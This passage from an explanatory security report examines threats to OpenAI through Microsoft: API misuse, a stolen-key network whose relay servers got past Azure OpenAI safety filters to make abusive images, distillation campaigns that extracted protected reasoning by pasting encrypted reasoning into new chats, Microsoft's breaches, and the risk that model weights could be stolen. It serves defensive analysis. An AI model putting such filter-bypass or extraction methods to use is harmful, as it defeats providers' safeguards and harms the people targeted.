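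Microsoft shared its findings with OpenAI, which disabled one API key and the account behind it. The account had made only a limited number of API calls. Microsoft had the malware from the victim's machines, and OpenAI could check what the account had done. The companies treated the case as misuse of a normal feature because the attackers had not exploited a flaw in OpenAI's software. Microsoft judged that the purpose was long-term espionage but did not attribute the attack to a particular state.

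### Stolen access to Azure's copy of the models

Microsoft acted alone against a network that resold access to Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. OpenAI could hardly have caught this misuse itself, since it cannot see requests sent to Microsoft's copies of the models.

According to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*, Microsoft discovered in late July 2024 that somebody was generating illicit content with its customers' API keys, which thieves had collected from public websites. In Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the company alleged that a network combined stolen keys with custom software, including relay servers that passed requests to Azure. This let its members bypass the safety filters and make thousands of harmful images, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

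Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. The court let Microsoft seize a website the network relied on, and some suspected members then wrote to Microsoft's lawyers, blaming one another. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), by February 2025 the company had named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and was preparing to refer the case to criminal investigators.

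Microsoft, the only plaintiff, listed OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and others among the companies the defendants had victimised. The defendants allegedly stole the use of the models, and they could have done what Microsoft describes without accessing the weights. Some of their tools also worked with stolen Google keys, and a customer who exposes a key publicly can let in strangers on any cloud, so the problem was not limited to Azure.

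### Copying a model through its answers

Other hostile users want to reproduce the model. One method is distillation, which means training another model on a large number of the original's answers. This can give a developer much of the original's ability without access to its protected weight files. Researchers commonly distil models for legitimate purposes, but OpenAI's terms forbid using the technique to build competing products.

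In autumn 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people taking a large amount of data through OpenAI's API and believed these people might be linked to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025). Microsoft notified OpenAI, and the two companies investigated together. The account came from unnamed people, and Microsoft declined to comment, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Microsoft probing If DeepSeek-linked group improperly obtained OpenAI data*. But OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had found evidence of distillation, and both companies reportedly blocked the suspicious accounts, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI say they blocked suspicious accounts possibly linked to Deepseek*.

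None of these reports explains how Microsoft noticed. OpenAI's API ran on Azure at the time, so Microsoft may have spotted unusual traffic on its own machines. It may also have been tracking the people already, as it had with the five hacking groups. If it relied on running the machines, it will see less of the requests that now run on Amazon's.

The dispute continued after the blocks. In a February 2026 memo to a US House committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models. Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters that OpenAI said it had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees develop ways around its access restrictions, using third-party services that disguised where requests came from.

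Three US agencies made broader accusations that September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies, and described distillation as central to how they develop AI. The agencies reported that the companies spread their requests across developers' own APIs, cloud providers and resellers so that no single firm would see the whole pattern. They urged model developers and cloud companies to compare what they see, much as Microsoft and OpenAI had reportedly done in 2024. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 more than six months after R1 first appeared, so this could be true only of later versions.

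OpenAI announced its next large case on September 30, 2026, without mentioning any help from Microsoft. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt to extract "protected reasoning", the internal record a model makes as it works through a task. Users can receive this record in encrypted form but are not supposed to read it. The attackers copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to write it out in plain text. They did not break the encryption or get into OpenAI's databases.

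According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, OpenAI noticed low-level activity on July 1, then saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI stopped the campaign. OpenAI attributed a core part of the activity to people working for Moonshot AI, a Chinese competitor, but published no evidence. It shared information with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Microsoft and OpenAI helped to found, so Microsoft may have received the warning along with OpenAI's competitors.

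OpenAI later reported that, in its own tests, the average success rate of attempts to extract reasoning fell from 54.0 percent against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra came out in September, after OpenAI had stopped the July campaign, so stopping those users had not made the next model hard to attack.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

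By 2026 the reassuring conclusion about GPT-4 was out of date. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 5, 2026) that models had gone from completing a few lines of code to working alone on complex tasks for hours or even days. Attackers were using AI agents too. On its security blog, Microsoft described "agentic-driven cloud attacks" by a group it calls Storm-3168, which used compromised software accounts to explore Azure environments, delete resources and get more credentials.

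Trusted Access for Cyber is OpenAI's programme for giving vetted defenders its strongest hacking-related capabilities. In April 2026, OpenAI agreed to give Microsoft its most capable models for security work, and in return Microsoft committed its security team to help protect OpenAI's models and infrastructure and the companies' shared customers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new Trusted Access program gives Microsoft its most capable models*. The companies' April 27 contract amendment also mentioned cybersecurity.

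Microsoft's access is not exclusive. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) listed 17 participating companies on April 16, including Oracle and several of Microsoft's competitors in security, but not Microsoft. Microsoft confirmed its own participation on May 1 in *From capability to responsibility* (2026), which also mentioned its work with Anthropic on a similar effort, Project Glasswing. OpenAI can therefore work with other security companies, and Microsoft can also get advanced models from Anthropic.

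The April arrangement goes further than the earlier cooperation because Microsoft agreed to help defend OpenAI's infrastructure as well as warn it about hostile users. The companies have not published how many people Microsoft assigned to this work, what access they have to OpenAI's systems, or what they have found. State-backed hackers had already broken into Microsoft's own systems more than once when it agreed to help.

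## Microsoft's security failures and what they meant for OpenAI

The most thoroughly investigated of these break-ins began in May 2023. A group with ties to the Chinese government, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, got into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government officials and private experts that studied major cyber incidents.

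### The stolen signing key

When someone signs in to a Microsoft service, the identity system issues an access token signed with a secret key. Other services check the signature before letting the holder in, so anyone with the key can forge a working token in another person's name. Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts.

Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it still replaced consumer keys by hand and stopped doing so that year after a major cloud outage linked to the process. It had no alarm to warn staff that an old key was still active, and the key still worked in 2023. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but it also gave access to a government department's mail because Microsoft had put its consumer and business keys in one shared list without properly updating the software that told them apart. Exchange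 Online, Microsoft's business email service, therefore accepted the forged tokens, which let the group open essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, through an alert its own security staff had written. The alert used a log of mailbox access that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. The staff contacted Microsoft on June 16, and the company took another ten days to discover that the group was forging tokens. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

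Microsoft considered 46 hypotheses about how the group got the key, but had confirmed none of them when the Board finished its review. In September 2023, Microsoft had said publicly that the key probably came from a file left behind by a crashed system. It soon realised that it had never found a file containing the key, but did not correct the statement until March 2024. The Board concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate".

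The attackers used forged tokens to read email, but the Board's findings don't show that they accessed Azure storage, where OpenAI kept its weights. Microsoft was confident, based on its logs and its tracking of the group, that the attack affected only Exchange Online. The Board said the key could also have given access to other Microsoft cloud applications, and to other companies' applications that relied on Microsoft to check identities, if they accepted consumer accounts or checked tokens incorrectly. A token signed with a consumer key would have worked on OpenAI's storage only if Azure storage had a similar flaw in how it checked tokens, and the Board did not report one.

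The unexplained theft of the signing key is more worrying for OpenAI than the stolen mail. Storm-0558 had entered Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 through an engineer's account, and Microsoft thought it had been looking for documents about identity systems and Azure management. The Board could not rule out that the group had taken other keys. A stolen key for business accounts might have given the group access to OpenAI's tenant, at least until the summer of 2023, when Microsoft replaced its other signing keys as a precaution.

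### Stolen mail and a leaked link

In late November 2023, Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group the US government attributes to Russia's foreign intelligence service, began a much simpler attack on Microsoft. It tried likely passwords on many accounts until one opened an old test account. According to Microsoft (2024), the group used that account's permissions to read a very small percentage of the company's mailboxes, including those of senior leaders and security staff. Microsoft detected the attack on January 12, 2024, and at first found no evidence that the group had reached customer environments, production systems, source code or "AI systems".

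In March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the hackers had used information from the stolen mail to get into some of its source code and internal systems. It still had no evidence that they had broken into the systems it runs for customers. It did not name the internal systems or repeat its January statement about AI systems. That omission may mean nothing, but it matters a little here because Microsoft holds its own copies of OpenAI's models.

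OpenAI's emails to Microsoft could also have exposed it. Some customers had emailed secrets, such as passwords or keys, to Microsoft, and the hackers were trying to use them. More than six months after the attack, Microsoft was still telling customers that the hackers had their emails, according to ITPro's *Microsoft confirms customer emails were accessed during Midnight Blizzard breach*. Microsoft did not publish a list of these customers. The two companies' staff must have written to each other often, so the stolen mailboxes may well have included some of OpenAI's mail, but we can only guess whether any of it contained a useful secret.

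Microsoft's own AI researchers also exposed private data accidentally. They published a link to some open-source image-recognition models, but the link gave access to the entire storage account. The account also held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers, passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages, according to *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* by Wiz, a cloud security company. The researchers first posted the link in July 2020 and later extended its expiry date to 2051. Wiz reported the link on June 22, 2023, and Microsoft disabled it two days later.

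Microsoft (2023) concluded that the link had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk, but did not mention the passwords and keys that Wiz found. Microsoft's scanner had detected the link earlier, but the finding was marked as a false alarm.

The mistake is relevant to OpenAI because someone holding a link of this type does not have to sign in through Entra ID and would not need approval in OpenAI's AccessManager. A careless employee at either company could in principle create such a link to stored weights. An outsider would still need a network route to the storage, which OpenAI's private connections are meant to block. Microsoft's link also let visitors overwrite files as well as copy them, so an attacker could have planted malicious code in the models that other researchers downloaded.

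### A way into any tenant

The flaw with the most direct bearing on OpenAI came to light in July 2025, when Dirk-jan Mollema, a Dutch security researcher, discovered that he could use his own test tenant to pose as any user in almost any other organisation's tenant. In *One Token to rule them all*, Mollema (2025) called it the most serious Entra ID flaw he would probably ever find. MITRE (2025), the non-profit that runs the public catalogue of software flaws, lists its severity as 10 out of 10.

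The flaw involved an undocumented type of token that Microsoft's services used to act for users when communicating with one another. An old interface to Entra ID failed to check which tenant these tokens came from. Customers' own security policies did not apply to the tokens, so stricter settings could not have protected them. The only customers not exposed were probably those in the separate clouds that Microsoft runs for some governments.

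An attacker could have used the flaw to pose as a tenant's most powerful administrator, who can grant themselves rights over anything the organisation keeps in Azure. Reading the tenant's list of users, groups and settings would have left no record. Making changes usually would have left one, but the changes would have looked like the work of a real administrator.

Mollema reported the flaw on July 14 and Microsoft fixed it three days later. Microsoft's internal monitoring data showed no sign that anyone had abused it. Mollema had tried each step only in tenants he was allowed to use, so nobody has publicly shown the full attack on a real target. SecurityWeek wrote that the harm could have been immense if a hostile state had found the flaw first. The Stack called Microsoft's first public notice, on September 4, "bare-bones".

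At least four other severe Entra ID flaws became public in 2026. MITRE's *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) rates one from January at 9.3. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42901* (2026) describes one from May, rated 10, that could have let an attacker with no account gain higher permissions. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-83941* (2026) describes one from September, rated 9.9, that required the attacker to have an ordinary account first. STAR Labs lists the May and September flaws as not exploited.

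The August flaw, also rated 10, could have let an outsider run their own code on Entra ID. Microsoft (2026) disclosed it on August 20 and listed it as already exploited, then corrected the listing the next day to say it had not been. Microsoft's own researchers had found the flaw, and the company did not immediately explain the correction, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. The public notices for these four flaws give too little detail to show whether an attacker could have used any of them to get from one customer's tenant into another's.

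A company that searches harder for flaws and publishes more of them will have a longer list, so the 2026 list is not proof that Entra ID is getting worse. The Board had urged cloud companies to publish every flaw, including those that require no action from customers, because customers cannot otherwise judge their risk. Microsoft said the only purpose of its August notice was transparency.

In June 2026, hackers also planted password-stealing code in Microsoft's open-source projects, many of them tools for Azure or for programming with AI, according to *Інструменти Microsoft з відкритим кодом були зламані, що дозволило викрасти паролі розробників* (Сизов, 2026). The code stole passwords from people who opened the infected tools. *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that someone had forgotten to change credentials after an earlier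 compromise. An OpenAI engineer who used one of these tools could have lost a password, but that risk did not depend on OpenAI being an Azure customer.

### Whether an intruder could have reached the weights

OpenAI's access controls depend on Entra ID and Azure, and in both 2023 and 2025 Microsoft's services accepted tokens they should have rejected. Someone using the flaw Mollema found could probably have posed as an OpenAI administrator, granted themselves rights over the storage and bypassed AccessManager. This assumes that OpenAI's research tenant worked like an ordinary one, which is likely but not publicly confirmed.

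The intruder would then have had to get the files past OpenAI's limits on outbound traffic. An administrator might have been able to change those limits, but the change would normally have left a record, and OpenAI's automated checks might soon have reversed it. The copying might not have taken long. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second could transfer in about four and a half hours. By comparison, Storm-0558 had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

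OpenAI's controls do not cover the copies of its models that Microsoft runs for itself and its customers. Mollema expected that an attacker moving from tenant to tenant would reach Microsoft's own tenant early, because Microsoft's consultants often have guest accounts with customers. Microsoft has not published where it keeps OpenAI's models or what other barriers protect them, so it is unclear whether the attacker could then have reached the models.

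No published account of these incidents describes a theft of OpenAI's weights. The lack of such reports is fairly good evidence against widespread abuse, because Microsoft checked its data for misuse of the 2025 flaw and, in 2023, could reliably identify forged tokens after revoking the stolen key. Any later use of that key had to be malicious.

The lack of any publicly known theft of OpenAI's models is weak evidence against a single careful theft. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, and a government that wanted a model for its own use would have no reason to reveal that it had one. Microsoft lacked the logs to work out how or when it lost the 2016 key, so it could have lost other things without knowing. Companies also do not always disclose the breaches they find. OpenAI's known breach, in early 2023, came through an internal staff forum rather than through Microsoft,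 and the public learned of it only when The New York Times reported it in July 2024.

On this evidence, OpenAI faced a real risk of theft through Microsoft, most clearly before the flaw was fixed on July 17, 2025. There is no public sign that anyone stole from OpenAI this way. The size of the risk is unknown because it depends on how long attackers could have known about the flaw and how quickly OpenAI would have noticed a false administrator.

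### Microsoft's reply

Microsoft's main answer to its critics is the Secure Future Initiative, which it announced in November 2023. Microsoft describes it as a multiyear effort to make the way it designs, builds, tests and operates its products more secure. The Board knew of the initiative but wanted Microsoft to go further, with a public plan with dates, direct oversight by the chief executive and directors, and possibly a delay to new features until security had improved. After the Midnight Blizzard attack, Microsoft promised to apply its current standards to its old systems even where this disrupted its business.

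Microsoft's November 2025 progress report, *Securing our future*, claimed steady progress in every area of the programme. Microsoft also reported that its engineers' sentiment about security had improved by nine points. This figure is relevant because the Board had criticised the company's culture, but it does not measure how hard the systems are to break into.

Microsoft's handling of individual flaws is better evidence, and it is mixed. Microsoft fixed the 2025 flaw within three days and discovered the August 2026 flaw on its own. But the 2025 flaw was in the kind of old system Microsoft had promised to clean up, and it was still there twenty months after the initiative began. Mollema noted that Microsoft had written about removing such insecure practices but had not disclosed how many of its services still used the tokens.

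OpenAI would arguably also be less safe on its own. Microsoft sees attacks on a vast number of customers and can connect them, while a single laboratory sees only the attacks on itself. *Storm-3168* (Weizman and Mudi, 2026), for example, turned one group's attacks on Azure into guidance for other customers. In 2023 only Microsoft could identify most of Storm-0558's victims, and the FBI told the Board that the company's help had been critically important. Microsoft has also shared its intelligence on hackers with OpenAI.

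This argument has merit, but the 2023 case also supports the opposite view. The State Department, a Microsoft customer, had a well-designed alert that caught what Microsoft had missed. The alert was possible only because the department had paid for detailed logs, so a customer's monitoring depends on the logs its provider makes available. The Board thought cloud companies should supply such logs at no extra charge. A very large provider is also a more attractive target than any one of its customers, and a flaw in a shared identity service can expose all of them at once.

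OpenAI did not have to choose between Microsoft and building everything itself, since it could also have rented from another large provider. The Board found that Microsoft's main competitors already had protections in 2023 that Microsoft lacked:

- Google kept a record of many of the tokens it issued, so it could reject one it had not made.
- Amazon used narrow signing keys, and each signed request could authorise only one specific action.
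- Oracle required each customer to have its own pair of keys.

All three companies now supply OpenAI with computing power. The Board's comparison predates most of Microsoft's reforms, so it does not show which cloud is safest in 2026. Moving some work to other clouds also does not protect the copies of the weights that remain on Azure.

### When a data centre loses power

Microsoft's security failures are not known to have affected OpenAI's users, but hosting faults have. On December 26, 2024, ChatGPT, the video generator Sora and OpenAI's API failed for several hours. OpenAI traced the outage to a power failure at a cloud provider's data centre. Microsoft reported a power problem at one of its American data centres the same day, when Azure was still OpenAI's exclusive cloud.

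OpenAI kept copies of its databases in other regions, but Microsoft had to switch to them manually. The delay therefore came partly from how OpenAI had set up its service and partly from Microsoft. Two weeks earlier, on December 11, OpenAI had caused a similar outage by changing its own monitoring software, and using a different host would not have prevented it. A second cloud would help in a power failure only if OpenAI also kept the necessary data there and could switch over quickly.
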